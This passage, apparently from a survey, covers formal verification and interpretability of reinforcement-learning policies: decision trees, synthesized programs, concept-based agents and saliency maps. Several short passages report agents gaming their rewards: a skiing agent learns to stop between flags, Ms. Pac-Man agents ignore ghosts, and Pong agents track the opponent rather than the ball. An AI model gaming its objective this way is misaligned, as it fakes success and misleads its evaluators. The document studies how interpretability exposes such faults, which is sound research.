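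A tree is convenient here because the target state lies in one leaf, so the whole tree behaves like one linear formula near the target. An optimisation program searches for a function V(s) = sᵀPs, where s contains the four state variables and P is a matrix. It then searches for the largest ρ such that V decreases at every state with V(s) ≤ ρ except the target. A run that starts in this region can't leave it, because V would have to rise.

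Calculating ρ took 3.9 seconds. The resulting region includes every state where all four variables are within 0.03 of zero, which for the angle is less than 2 degrees. This box is only about 13% of the usual set of starting states by volume, although the full region may be larger. The proof also uses a polynomial approximation of the real equations. An alternative method that checks the state space point by point ran for over ten minutes and covered a region 10¹⁵ times smaller.

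The argument has a gap at the leaf's boundary. Bastani and colleagues count every state that lies both in the leaf and in the region where V decreases. But a run starting in such a state could cross the threshold into the other leaf, where a different formula applies and nobody has shown that V decreases. Choosing a smaller ρ, so that the whole region fits inside the leaf, would close this gap.

### How far a single decision can be trusted

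Even without a model of the environment, one can check how much sensor error a decision tolerates. A policy is robust at a state up to a distance ε if it chooses the same action whenever each input changes by at most ε. For example, a car that goes when the gap exceeds 3 m will still go at a gap of 4.2 m if its sensor is wrong by less than 1.2 m. In a larger tree, each leaf covers a box of inputs, and the decision tolerates any error smaller than the distance to the nearest box with a different action. Solving one small linear program for each leaf with a different action gives this distance.

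Bastani and colleagues did this for their 769-node Atari Pong tree at five random states. Each calculation took under 3 seconds, and the distances ranged from 0.5 to 2.8. For comparison, they ran Reluplex, a solver for neural networks, at the same five states on a network with the same seven inputs. Reluplex took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four of them and found no answer within an hour on the fifth. Its answers were precise to within 0.1, compared with 0.00001 for the tree.

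These timings are from 2018, and network verifiers have improved since then. Marzari and colleagues list Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, among the current tools. The tree had also copied a network that takes images as input, so the comparison used a different network.

Robustness isn't the same as safety. If a tree drives towards an obstacle for all sensor readings within a wide range, its decision is robust but unsafe. A decision can also be safe without being robust. At a gap of 3.01 m, an error of one centimetre can change the car's action from "go" to "stop", but both actions are safe there.

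### Violations between decisions

The proofs about runs described so far check the state once per step, but a real vehicle also moves between decisions. Suppose a drone flies under a ceiling 1 m high and decides every 0.2 seconds. At one decision it is at 0.98 m and rising at 1 m/s, and its controller accelerates it downward at 10 m/s². It is back at 0.98 m at the next decision, so it passes both checks, even though its path goes above the ceiling, to 1.03 m, halfway between them.

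Schilling, Lukina and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time*, present a method that covers the time between decisions. It follows whole sets of states through the closed loop:

1. Take a set of states that the system could be in when the policy makes a decision.
2. Send the set down the tree. If all its states give the same answer to a question, the whole set follows that branch. Otherwise, split the set at the threshold and send each part down its own branch.
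3. Each part now has a single action. Use the equations of motion to compute a set that contains every state the system can pass through before the next decision, and check it against the unsafe states.
4. Compute where each part can be at the next decision, and return to step 1.

In this example, the car has a threshold of 3 m and starts with a gap of 2.5 to 5 m. The tree splits this range at 3 m. Gaps from 2.5 to 3 m stay the same, while gaps above 3 and up to 5 m shrink to above 1 and up to 3 m. At the next decision every gap is at most 3 m, so the car stops and the set of gaps no longer changes. Once a round adds no new states, the reachable set is complete and the result holds for any length of time.

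Schilling and colleagues tested the method on trees for four systems, all copied from neural networks:

| System | Nodes in the tree | What the proof shows | Starting states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | 177 | It stays inside a corridor and reaches the goal within 30 decisions | Two position coordinates within 0.05 of zero, everything else exactly zero |
| Cart-pole | 5 | The pole stays within 0.06 radians of upright, for unlimited time | All four variables within 0.05 of zero, plus a small set with faster rotation |
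| Acrobot, an arm with two links that has to swing up | 7 and 9 (two trees) | The free end reaches the required height | One exact state and a square 0.001 radians wide |
| Mountain car, which has to gain momentum to climb a hill | 9 | The car reaches the top within 132 steps, in a model with discrete steps | At rest, in 30% of the usual range of positions |

The starting sets are small, especially for the acrobot. A claim that its arm "always" swings up would be true only for starting states that nobody could reproduce with a physical arm.

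The quadrotor's tree imitates a network that another team verified in 2019. That team had to divide the starting states into 16 parts and took 10 to 59 minutes to verify each one. Schilling and colleagues verified the tree for the whole starting set at once, and their paper gives two different times, 84 seconds and 6.5 minutes. The verification methods also differ, so the speed-up isn't entirely due to the tree.

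The cart-pole proof has no time limit, but it covers only the pole. The tree pushes the cart left if the pole leans left by more than 0.014 radians or rotates left faster than a set speed, and otherwise pushes it right. It doesn't use the cart's position, so it can't react when the cart approaches the end of the track. Readers can see this limitation in the tree, but the proof doesn't address it. König and colleagues tested a property that requires the cart to stay on the track, so the failures they found don't contradict this proof.

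### Why a readable tree can be hard to verify

Schilling and colleagues also prove that, when runs have no time limit, no algorithm can correctly decide for every decision tree policy whether all runs reach a goal without entering an unsafe state. The problem is undecidable even if each action only adds fixed amounts to the state variables.

The proof shows that a tree can act as a two-counter machine, a very simple computer that stores two whole numbers, called counters. Each line of the machine's program adds 1 to a counter, subtracts 1, jumps to another line if a counter is zero, or stops. These machines can in principle carry out any computation, and no algorithm can decide, for every such machine, whether it will ever stop.

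To imitate a two-counter machine, a tree needs three state variables: the two counters and the number of the current line. The tests in the tree identify the line, and the action at the leaf changes the variables as that line specifies. A program that could verify every tree could therefore determine, for every two-counter machine, whether it will stop, which no program can do.

With a time limit, the problem is decidable but PSPACE-complete. This means that an algorithm can solve it using memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size, but the problem is at least as hard as any other that can be solved within such a memory limit. Nobody knows a fast algorithm for PSPACE-complete problems, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

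The trees in the undecidability proof are readable. For any state, a person can find the current line of the program and say what will happen next, but can't always say whether the program will ever stop.

These results cover the worst case, and the proofs in the table show that individual trees can be manageable. In practice, the main difficulty is splitting. If every set splits in two at each of 30 decisions, the method ends up with over a billion sets. Each split can also add error, because the method replaces complicated shapes with boxes that enclose them. A general-purpose reachability tool analysed the first four decisions of cart-pole in 22 seconds but got stuck at the fifth, when the splitting began.

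Schilling and colleagues found that the number of nodes in a tree isn't necessarily a good measure of how hard it is to verify, because several leaves may share an action and a run may never visit some of them. The difficulty depends more on how often the reachable sets lie across a threshold. Their method failed on a harder version of cart-pole, in which the pole starts hanging down and the controller has to swing it up first.

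This type of analysis can even be easier for a neural network than for a tree. A network that outputs a continuous value, such as a steering angle, usually gives similar outputs for similar states, so states that start close together tend to stay close. A tree can switch from full left to full right at a threshold, which sends nearby states on either side of it in different directions.

### Using failed proofs for training

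Repairing the Pong tree after the proof failed required a person who understood the counterexample. König and colleagues automate this repair for trees of depth 7 trained directly by reinforcement learning. Their verifier also follows sets of states, and it saves memory by dropping any set contained in another with the same action. When a set becomes unsafe, the program traces it back to a point where a better action might still help (ten steps earlier in cart-pole). Half of the new training episodes start from such points, and the verifier then checks the retrained tree.

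In cart-pole, the loop with counterexamples raised the average number of steps proven safe from 63.8 to at least 92.7, while the same loop without them reached at least 85.2. No tree was proven safe for all 200 steps, mostly because the verifier ran out of memory, which happened in 40 of 48 runs. The average reward also fell, from 496 to 423 out of 500. König and colleagues say these proofs cover about nine times as many steps as earlier ones for cart-pole trees. This is true of the earlier ten-step proofs, but the comparison leaves out Schilling and colleagues' proof that the pole stays up indefinitely.

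The step counts are probably too pessimistic, because the verifier over-approximates the reachable states. König and colleagues divided each starting region that led to a violation into 16 smaller ones. In 16 of 21 cases, the verifier could then get past the step where it had first reported a violation. An "unsafe" verdict therefore doesn't prove that the policy is unsafe, but the verifier's proofs of safety are sound. It rounds every bound outwards so that the computer's rounding errors can't invalidate a proof.

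The method did better on mountain car. The property to prove was that the car reaches the top within 200 steps from every usual starting position, and none of the original trees satisfied it. After at most five rounds of retraining, 53 of 60 runs ended with a complete proof. Retraining without the counterexamples produced a complete proof in 46 of 60 runs, so much of the gain came from repeated training and checking.

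Retraining also makes more work for readers than manual repair does. The manual repair of the Pong tree added one question and left the rest unchanged, but retraining can change any threshold or action, so someone who has studied the old tree has to start again with the new one.

### Proofs for many trees at once

Machine learning engineers often combine several trees into an ensemble. Each tree scores the possible actions, and the policy chooses the action with the highest total. *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Jain, Cascioli and colleagues, 2024) verifies such policies with up to 30 trees of depth up to 15. People can't usefully read an ensemble of that size, because each decision depends on a path through every tree.

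Predicate abstraction divides the states into a small number of groups using chosen yes-or-no questions about them. A program then draws an arrow from group A to group B if the policy's action in at least one state in A can lead to a state in B. If no path of arrows leads from the starting states to an unsafe group, the policy is safe no matter how long it runs.

Suppose the car with threshold 3 starts with a gap above 5 m, and the only question is whether d is above 5. An arrow leads from the "yes" group to the "no" group, which includes collisions, so the method finds a possible crash. After detecting that no real run crashes, the method adds a question, such as whether d is above 0. No arrow now leads from gaps above 0 to gaps of 0 or less, which is the inductive proof from the beginning of this section in another form.

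Drawing the arrows requires answering many small questions about the ensemble. Jain and colleagues use Veritas, a tool designed for tree ensembles, which normally accepts only separate limits for each variable. A condition such as d′ = d − 2 links two variables, so it doesn't fit this format. They therefore add extra trees to the ensemble, which lower the score of the action in question so much that the policy can't choose it in any state that breaks the condition. The number of extra trees grows exponentially with the number of variables in a condition, but the conditions in these problems usually contain only a few.

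The test problems included stacking blocks, transporting packages, and storing aircraft parts at an Airbus factory so that one rack always stays free. Veritas was at least ten times faster than Z3 and another general-purpose solver on all but the smallest problems. The ensembles had learned from neural networks and mostly performed about as well. With one exception, they were also faster to verify than the networks, often by orders of magnitude. In several cases, Veritas proved an ensemble safe, sometimes within seconds, while the proof for its network was unfinished after 12 hours.

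The results for these problems include only ensembles that hadn't failed in simulation, so they don't show how often an ensemble would be safe without this selection. On some problems, existing general-purpose verification programs did as well as or better than this method.

Jain and colleagues also tested a small wheeled robot that must not drive into a wall. Their model of the robot's distance sensors allows more readings than can occur, so a proof of safety also holds for the more exact model, but a reported collision might not. For one safe network, verification took about the same time however far from the wall the robot started. A method that follows the robot step by step would normally need more computation for a longer approach.

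Another of the robot's networks drove it into the wall. The ensembles trained to imitate that network were proven safe, because they turn in the last step before the wall instead of driving forward. Nothing in their training encouraged this difference, and Jain and colleagues call it a coincidence. If an operator had relied on the ensembles' proof but kept running the network, the robot would have hit the wall.

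## Policies written as programs or built on named concepts

The trees in the previous two sections mostly compare one variable with one threshold at each node and end in a fixed action. Many control rules don't fit this form. For example, a driver holding a steady speed presses the pedal in proportion to how far the speed is from the target. A tree can only approximate this rule in steps, each of which needs its own leaf, while a program can express it in one line. Programs are still rare among readable policies. Saulières lists eight works that use them, and in five of these the program imitates an opaque policy.

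### Searching for a program that drives

Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, search for programs that drive a car in the racing simulator TORCS. There are too many possible programs to search them all, so a person first writes a sketch that fixes the program's general shape and leaves gaps for the search to fill. The TORCS sketch allows if-conditions on sensor readings that switch between PID controllers, which are standard in industry. A PID controller computes its output from an error, the difference between a target and a measurement. It multiplies the current error, the sum of recent errors and the latest change in the error each by a constant, then adds the results.

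A previously trained neural network guides the search. The algorithm tries programs similar to its current best one, tunes their constants, and keeps the program whose outputs are closest to the network's on a set of recorded situations. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) explains that the algorithm then uses DAGGER to add situations from the program's own laps.

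The search needs both the sketch and the network. Without the sketch, it found within twelve hours no program that could finish a lap. When only the network was removed, it found a program for the easier of two tracks, with a lap time of 2:07 minutes instead of 1:02, but none for the harder track.

One of the resulting programs controls acceleration. If the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track, the target engine speed is 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1, and otherwise it is 0.40. With e for the target minus the current engine speed, the program computes

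acceleration = 3.97 · e + 0.01 · (sum of the last five errors) + 48.79 · (previous engine speed − current engine speed).

The program uses two of the 29 available sensors. It is slower than the network, at 61.6 seconds per lap against 54.3 on the easier track and 2:39 minutes against 1:50 on the harder one, but it steers much more steadily. Verma and colleagues also tested the programs and networks on four tracks not used in training. The programs finished on all four, while the networks crashed on all four. When the sensors for engine speed and track position failed half the time, the program for the easier track drove 1,976 metres before crashing, and the network drove 21 metres.

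These results come from tests on a handful of tracks. The program also drives more slowly and uses fewer sensors than the network. Either difference could explain why it crashes less, so a network that drove slowly with two sensors might do just as well.

### What the racing proofs cover

Verma and colleagues prove two properties of this program. The more interesting one is smoothness. If the engine speed has changed by less than 0.006 in total over the last few readings, the acceleration output changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. The program is short enough to check this by hand. The term with 48.79 can change by at most 48.79 × 0.006, or about 0.29. The term with 3.97 can change by about 0.02 because of the engine speed, and by another 3.97 × 0.04, or about 0.16, if the target switches between 0.44 and 0.40. The sum of errors adds less than 0.01. The total is about 0.48.

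The other property is that the outputs stay within fixed limits, such as an acceleration between −54.53 and 53.03. Verma and colleagues admit that this isn't very useful in TORCS, because the simulator already cuts the outputs off at its own limits.

Both proofs check the program one step at a time, so neither shows that the car stays on the track. A car can accelerate smoothly and still hit a wall. A proof that rules this out would need equations for the car and the track, and Verma and colleagues don't attempt one. The only evidence that the program drives safely is from the test laps.

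### Finding a program together with its proof

Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, include the environment in the search. Their tool accepts a program only if it also finds an inductive invariant that excludes every unsafe state. The invariant is the set of states where a function E is at most 0, and E must have three properties:

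- E is above 0 in every unsafe state.
- E is at most 0 in every starting state.
- E never increases from one step to the next.

A run then starts with E at or below 0 and can never reach a state where E is above 0. Suppose the state is a single number x, the policy halves it at every step, runs start between −1 and 1, and values of 2 or more are unsafe. Then E = x² − 1 has all three properties. Unlike the Lyapunov function from the previous section, E doesn't have to show that the system comes to rest.

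In the main example, a pendulum starts within 20 degrees of upright and must stay within 90 degrees. The tool tunes the two constants in a formula until its outputs are close to those of a trained network. During tuning, entering an unsafe state incurs a large penalty. The result is −12.05 × angle − 5.87 × angular velocity, which pushes against both the lean and the swing. A solver then looks for a polynomial E of degree 4.

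If the solver finds no E, the tool shrinks the set of starting states until it can prove some program safe for those that remain. It then picks a starting state that no proof covers yet and repeats the process there. The final policy is a list of formulas, each with an invariant that also serves as the condition for using that formula. The process is not guaranteed to finish.

The policies from this process are only partly readable. When Zhu and colleagues tightened the pendulum's limit to 23 degrees, the tool needed three formulas. Each has two terms and is easy to understand. But the condition that selects a formula is a polynomial with 13 terms and coefficients as large as 115,496, so a reader can't tell by looking which formula applies to a given state.

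The tool found a safe program for all 15 control tasks in the study, taking between 41 seconds and about 20 minutes on each. The tasks include cooling a data centre, regulating blood glucose and keeping eight cars in a platoon at safe distances. In eight of the tasks, the neural network had violated the safety property at least once in 1,000 simulated runs. Whether the solver succeeded depended on the degree of the polynomial. With degree 2, it found no invariant for the pendulum within two hours, and with degree 8 it ran out of time on the platoon.

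As with distilled trees, the proof doesn't apply to the network, and the programs also perform worse than the networks. In cart-pole, the program takes 1,913 steps on average to settle, while the network with the program as a backup takes 681. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend running the network and letting the program take over whenever the network's action would lead out of the invariant. The proof then covers the combined system. A later section covers such shields. However, in the pendulum task with the 23-degree limit, the program intervened in 65 of 5 million decisions, so it explains almost nothing about how the system normally behaves.

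These proofs hold for any length of time, but they depend on models that advance in steps of 0.01 seconds and replace functions such as sine with polynomials. The models can also include disturbances up to a set limit, which Zhu and colleagues propose to estimate by fitting a normal distribution to measurements. A normal distribution has no largest value, so real disturbances will sometimes exceed any such limit.

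If the environment changes, someone has to redo the proof. For a cart-pole with a pole 15 cm longer, producing a new program and proof took 239 seconds, while training a network of the size used in that test took at least 1,500 seconds.

The network serves only as a guide in this method. Zhu and colleagues also tried to train a linear formula for the pendulum directly, with a tight limit on the force, and failed, whereas imitating a network quickly produced one that worked. The proof doesn't depend on where the program came from, so it would be worth as much if a language model had written the program, provided that someone else had written the safety property and the environment model. If the language model writes those as well, it can make the same mistake in all three, and the proof will succeed despite the mistake.

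### Safety while the agent is still learning

The tool of Zhu and colleagues starts with a finished network, so it can't prevent accidents during training. Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, present a method called REVEL, which aims to keep every policy along the way safe. It begins with a simple backup policy that a person has written and proved safe, and then repeats three steps:

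1. Train a network to imitate the backup policy, and combine the two. The network acts if all the states that could follow its action lie inside the backup's invariant. Otherwise the backup acts.
2. Improve the network by reinforcement learning. The combination remains safe whatever the network learns, since its safety depends only on the backup, the invariant and the check.
3. Build a new backup that imitates the improved combination as closely as possible and is still provably safe, and compute its invariant.

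The backup consists of linear formulas, each for one region of the state space, so the verifier never has to check a network. This was necessary because the network verifiers of the time couldn't verify any of the study's networks within half an hour. Updating the backup makes the policy less cautious. In a task where a robot has to drive around an obstacle, its path bends sharply where a fixed backup takes over, while REVEL's path is smooth.

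Anderson and colleagues compared REVEL with DDPG, an ordinary training method that they gave a penalty for violations, and with CPO, a constrained training method. Both violated the safety property during training in 8 of 10 tasks. Four of the tasks show how much the results vary:

| Task | Violations per training run, DDPG | Violations per training run, CPO | REVEL's time on the network | REVEL's time on the backup |
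|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following another car | 4 | 673 | 18 minutes | 1 minute |
| Pendulum | 92 | 9,906 | 22 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Driving in two dimensions with noise | 107 | 0 | 16 minutes | 7.1 hours |
| Driving around an obstacle and back | 4,956 | 22 | 73 minutes | 4.4 hours |

REVEL's final policies performed about as well as DDPG's or better in 7 of the 10 tasks. But REVEL needs extra computing time, most of which goes into building new backups, even though it builds only five per training run.

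The paper defines a safe policy as one that never reaches an unsafe state, but the guarantees in its experiments cover only a fixed number of steps, counted from any state in the invariant. They also depend on a worst-case model, which maps each state and action to a set that must contain every possible next state. Anderson and colleagues wrote these models by hand from the physics of each task. If the task is to follow another car, for example, the model has to allow for the hardest braking that the car in front is capable of. If the real car can brake harder, the proof no longer applies. Anderson and colleagues warn that users who specify the environment badly may believe that a system is safe when it isn't.

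REVEL's result also explains less than the racing program does. A person can read the backup to learn what the system does when the network's action fails the check, but otherwise the network acts, and it is as opaque as any other neural network.

### Deciding from named objects

The programs above receive a few meaningful numbers, such as an angle or an engine speed, but an agent that receives only screen images has no such numbers. Concept-based policies produce them in a first stage, which turns the image into a list of objects with names and positions. A second stage uses only this list to choose an action.

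Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built concept bottleneck agents for nine Atari games. The agents start from the objects in a game and use simple formulas to compute relations, such as the distance between two objects or the speed of one. A small network learns to act on these relations, and VIPER turns it into a decision tree. In all nine games, these agents scored about as well as networks that learn from pixels, or better.

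In the state that the team examined, the tree for Pong based its action on the vertical distance between the two paddles and made little use of the ball's position. This is because the game moves the opponent's paddle after the ball with a small delay, which keeps that paddle and the ball at almost the same height. Over 100,000 frames, the correlation between their vertical positions was 99.6%. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle the more reliable signal.

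Delfosse and colleagues then tested this explanation by making the opponent invisible while letting it keep playing. An agent that watches the ball should play almost as well, but the scores fell to the level of random play. The same happened to agents that learn from pixels, which have no tree to read. The test confirmed the dependence on the opponent that the tree had only suggested. It also showed that agents of quite different designs shared this fault, which had gone unnoticed in one of the most heavily studied games in the field.

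The team corrected the fault by removing the opponent from the list of objects and retraining the agent. The new agent plays both versions of the game, and its score in the original is as good as before (17.5 against 17.2). Its choice can't depend on the reported position of the opponent, because the tree no longer receives it. An outsider can confirm this from the list of inputs without running the game.

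Changing the reward is a less reliable way to correct an agent. In a skiing game, the agent was supposed to pass between pairs of flags, so the team added a reward based on its distance to the flags. The agent learned to stop between them. It skied properly only after the team added another reward for speed.

### Editing a program by hand

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) presents INTERPRETER, a method that copies a network into a decision tree without retraining and prints the tree as a short Python program. The program's conditions can compare two variables, such as the heights of the ball and the paddle, so the tree needs many fewer nodes. With 64 nodes, the programs matched or beat the networks they were copied from in 6 of 8 Atari games, but they failed to control two simulated walking and hopping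 robots.

The Pong program had the same fault, because one of its six conditions used the opponent's height. Kohler and colleagues replaced the opponent's height with the ball's. The edited program played as well as the original in the normal game and kept that performance in a version where the opponent stands still after returning the ball.

In Seaquest, a submarine is supposed to rescue divers, but the game gives no points for picking them up. Adding one line at the top of the program, which sends the submarine upward once it has a diver, raised the share of games in which it saved at least one diver from 18.6% to 98.5%. But because the line comes first, it overrides every rule below it, including any that would have avoided an enemy overhead. The 98.5% figure doesn't measure how often this happens. Editing a readable program creates a new policy, so any earlier test or proof has to be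 repeated.

Even in a tiny program, the effects of some edits are hard to foresee. Kohler and colleagues also copied an expert's rule for fertilising maize, which gives doses of 27, 35 and 54 units after 39, 45 and 80 days. The copy gives the same doses as the expert, but one of its conditions is whether nitrogen minus days since planting is below −17.5. If "nitrogen" means the total applied so far, which seems likely from the numbers, this condition becomes true on day 45 after a dose of 27, and on day 80 after doses of 27 and 35. The subtraction gives the right dates but makes no agricultural sense. Someone who raised the first dose from 27 to 30 would also delay the second dose to day 48, probably without noticing.

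In a survey by Kohler and colleagues, 19 machine learning practitioners rated INTERPRETER's Pong policy as easier to interpret and trust than policies from three other methods. These ratings are opinions about one game and don't show whether the participants could have found a faulty rule.

### The step before the program

A proof about a concept-based policy covers its decision stage but not the component that supplies the object positions. The two Atari studies avoided this problem by reading the objects from the game's memory, where they are almost always correct. A robot usually needs a neural network to find pedestrians in a camera image, and nobody has proved that this network locates them correctly.

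One wrong position estimate can make the car from the previous section crash, even though its program is proven safe. The car moves 2 m per step and stops if the gap to an obstacle is at most 3 m. If the obstacle is 1.5 m away but the vision network reports 5 m, the program lets the car move, and it hits the obstacle. The proof is correct, but it is about the reported gap and applies to the real gap only as long as the two agree.

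If the reported gap is never wrong by more than 1 m, the car goes only when the real gap is above 2 m, so it still can't crash. In general, a threshold of 2 m plus the largest possible error is enough. But if a vision network can overlook an obstacle altogether, its error has no upper limit, so no threshold can be set this way.

Delfosse and colleagues made their simulated extractor miss objects 5% of the time and added random errors of about 3 pixels to the positions. Agents with a network as the decision stage still learned to play about as well as before in every game except Kangaroo. This is a good result for a game, but the same miss rate would be unsafe for the car. If the car stands 1.5 m from an obstacle, misses it in 5% of decisions independently, and treats a missed obstacle as a clear road, the probability that it stays still for 100 decisions is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Combining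 readings over time, for example with the Kalman filters that Delfosse and colleagues suggest, would help a lot, but the proof would then have to include the filter.

The list of objects can also be incomplete. Kohler and colleagues point out that an agent in Seaquest can't react to a low oxygen supply if the oxygen bar isn't among its inputs, and that an extractor may treat the walls in Ms. Pac-Man as background. A proof about the decision stage can't reveal this gap, because the missing hazard doesn't appear in the property, the program or the model. But a reader who knows the game might notice that the program never mentions oxygen.

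Defenders of these methods can reply that many safety-critical systems don't take images as input. ACAS Xu receives seven numbers, the gear-selection tables receive three, and a cruise control can measure the gap with radar. Radar and similar sensors have known error limits, which an engineer can write into the environment model. A proof about such a system can reasonably start from named quantities, and most of the examples that Zhu and colleagues verified are controllers of this kind.

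The reply works less well for the lane-keeping example, in which the controller must keep a car between the lane markings. The model treats the car's position in the lane as known, but a real car generally estimates it using a camera and a neural network. The proof for the steering program is as valid as the one for the pendulum, but using it on a road would also require showing how far off the estimated position can be in rain, at night and where the markings have worn away.

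## Saliency maps, counterfactuals and policy summaries

An operator who keeps running a neural network on raw images has no tree, program or list of objects to read. Post-hoc explanations leave the network unchanged and give people something to look at, such as a coloured map, an altered image or a selection of scenes. None of these contains a safety claim, so people have to infer one, and much of the research on these methods is about whether such inferences can be trusted.

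### How a saliency map is made

A saliency map marks the parts of an input to which the network's output is sensitive. A quick way to make one is to compute gradients. For an output f(x), such as the score of one action, the saliency of pixel xᵢ is the derivative ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ, which measures how fast the output changes as the pixel gets slightly brighter. For object saliency, a program finds each whole object by matching the image against stored templates, paints over it in the background colour, and measures how much the Q-values change.

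Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found gradient maps hard to interpret, partly because a change along the gradient tends to produce images that could never occur in the game. They blur a small region of the image and measure how the policy's output changes:

S(i, j) = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

Here, I is the current frame, and I′ is the same frame with the area around pixel (i, j) blurred. π is the list of scores the network gives the actions before converting them to probabilities. The saliency is half the sum of the squared changes in these scores. Greydanus and colleagues compute it for every fifth pixel in each direction, which for their 80 × 80 images means 256 blurred copies of each frame.

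For example, a Pong agent gives "up" a score of 2.0 and "down" a score of 1.0. Blurring the ball changes the scores to 1.0 and 1.8, so the ball's saliency is ½(1.0² + 0.8²) = 0.82. Blurring an empty corner instead gives scores of 1.9 and 1.0, so the corner's saliency is only 0.005. The ball therefore appears much brighter than the corner on the saliency map.

The formula measures changes in the scores, so it can give a region high saliency even when blurring that region doesn't change the agent's behaviour. If blurring a region raises both scores by 2, to 4.0 and 3.0, the region's saliency is ½(2² + 2²) = 4, almost five times that of the ball. But the probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, which is still 1, so the agent acts as before.

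### What the maps have helped to find

The best case for saliency maps is that they can point to a fault that nobody notices by watching the agent. Greydanus and colleagues tested this by deliberately building in a fault. They trained networks to imitate an expert player in three Atari games and encoded the expert's next action in a few "hint pixels" at the top of the screen. A network can score well by reading the hints but may fail without them. Control networks got random values in the same pixels. The team couldn't tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play, but their saliency maps differed clearly in all three games.

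The maps also suggested faults that nobody had planted. In Ms. Pac-Man, several half-trained agents were sensitive to the corridors they had already cleared but not to the ghosts, which they failed to avoid. The team therefore checked the reward and found that an agent lost nothing when a ghost caught it. In the racing game Enduro, an agent responded to distant mountains instead of the car it had to avoid.

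The Pong agent is a less certain case. It beat the game's built-in opponent over 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent couldn't return. While the agent set up this shot, the map showed almost no sensitivity to anything except its own paddle, not even to the ball. The team had assumed that the agent lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top, but concluded from the map that it had learned a fixed series of moves that works because the game is deterministic. That is plausible, but it is an interpretation of a map, and a match against a different opponent would be a better test.

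### Forty-six claims and three tests

Researchers rarely run such tests. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed 90 papers that cited saliency methods for reinforcement learning. In 11 of them they found 46 claims about agents based on saliency maps. All 46 treat the bright areas as what the agent focuses on, and 40 also explain its behaviour. Only three come with further experimental evidence. For one, that evidence is more saliency maps from other runs. For the other two, researchers changed the image to see how the agent would react.

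Some of the claims are impossible to test. One is that an agent noticed a diver but misunderstood it as an enemy and shot at it. An experiment can show whether the agent shoots at divers, but it is unclear what result would show that it hadn't misunderstood them. Atrey and colleagues therefore propose a template:

(set of concepts X) is salient ⇒ the agent has learned (representation R), resulting in (behaviour B).

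In the game Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Skilled agents open a tunnel through the wall so that the ball can bounce behind it and clear many bricks quickly. Saliency maps can highlight the tunnel, and a popular explanation is that the agent aims at it. Written in the template, this explanation becomes the claim that the bricks are salient, the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, and as a result it moves the paddle to send the ball there. An experimenter can change or measure what each part describes.

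Blurring isn't enough for such an experiment, because no state of the game looks like a blurred frame. Atrey and colleagues used Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets an experimenter move an object or change a number and then draws a normal frame. They tested three claims, each with gradient, perturbation and object saliency maps.

If the Breakout agent has learned to recognise tunnels, the bright patch on the saliency map should move with the tunnel. Instead, the patch faded when the team shifted the bricks to the left and became stronger when they shifted them to the right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well didn't restore the original pattern. The saliency therefore depends on where the tunnel is. The agent may still aim at tunnels in the usual place, but these maps don't support the general claim that it aims at tunnels wherever they appear.

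The second claim was about Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, in which the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. The team reset the displayed score to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, fixed it at one value, or made it count down from 3,000. These changes don't affect the rules of the game, but they all made the agent perform worse, to differing degrees, typically because it died early. The score's saliency hardly changed. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was at most 0.27, and it was statistically significant for only one of the four changes. The maps had correctly marked the score as something that affects the agent, but the score's saliency did not indicate which changes would make the agent die early.

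The third claim was that the agent playing Amidar had learned to identify nearby enemies and avoid them, because enemies close to the player looked brighter on the saliency maps than distant ones. Over 1,000 frames, the team found no consistent relationship between an enemy's distance and its saliency. When they moved the enemies closer or further away, the correlations for the five enemies lay between −0.06 and 0.04.

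These experiments cover two games and one training method, and the team chose which claims to test, so the results don't show how often saliency claims are false. But all three claims had looked reasonable, and the tests didn't fully support any of them. The paper recommends using saliency maps to explore an agent's behaviour, but not to explain it. Some later work still uses them as explanations. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026), for example, uses gradient maps to find where a network "directs its attention", and counts a pixel as attended if its gradient exceeds a threshold.

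### Are the maps faithful, and can someone fake them?

A saliency map itself may fail to show what the network uses. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) tested five methods on 1,000 states from each of four games. One test replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting with the output layer, which computes the action scores. A map that depends on what the network has learned should then look completely different. Most methods passed, but maps from the blurring method changed little when the output layer was randomized, even though that layer most directly influences the decision.

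The blurring formula adds up the changes for all actions. When Huber and colleagues replaced it with one that considers only the chosen action, the maps depended much more strongly on the learned weights. *Explain Your Move* (2019) had already proposed a method, SARFA, that gives a region a high value only if changing it affects the chosen action in particular.

The second test overwrites every pixel of an image, then restores about 1% of them at a time, starting with the most salient. If the saliency map is faithful, the network's preference for its original action should return quickly. The results depended heavily on what replaced the pixels. In Pac-Man with black pixels, SARFA scored 1.70 and a random map scored 0.06. With random noise, SARFA scored −0.74 and the random map scored −0.22. Random maps narrowly beat every method in two of the four games when the test used noise. SARFA and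 one other method did better with noise after the team changed how these methods alter the image, but they then did about as badly as random maps with black pixels.

Later papers report better results. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) trains a separate network, VisionMask, to produce a map for each action, and finds improvements in faithfulness and robustness. Scores in the earlier tests changed so much with the replacement colour that such an improvement is convincing only if it holds across several versions of a test.

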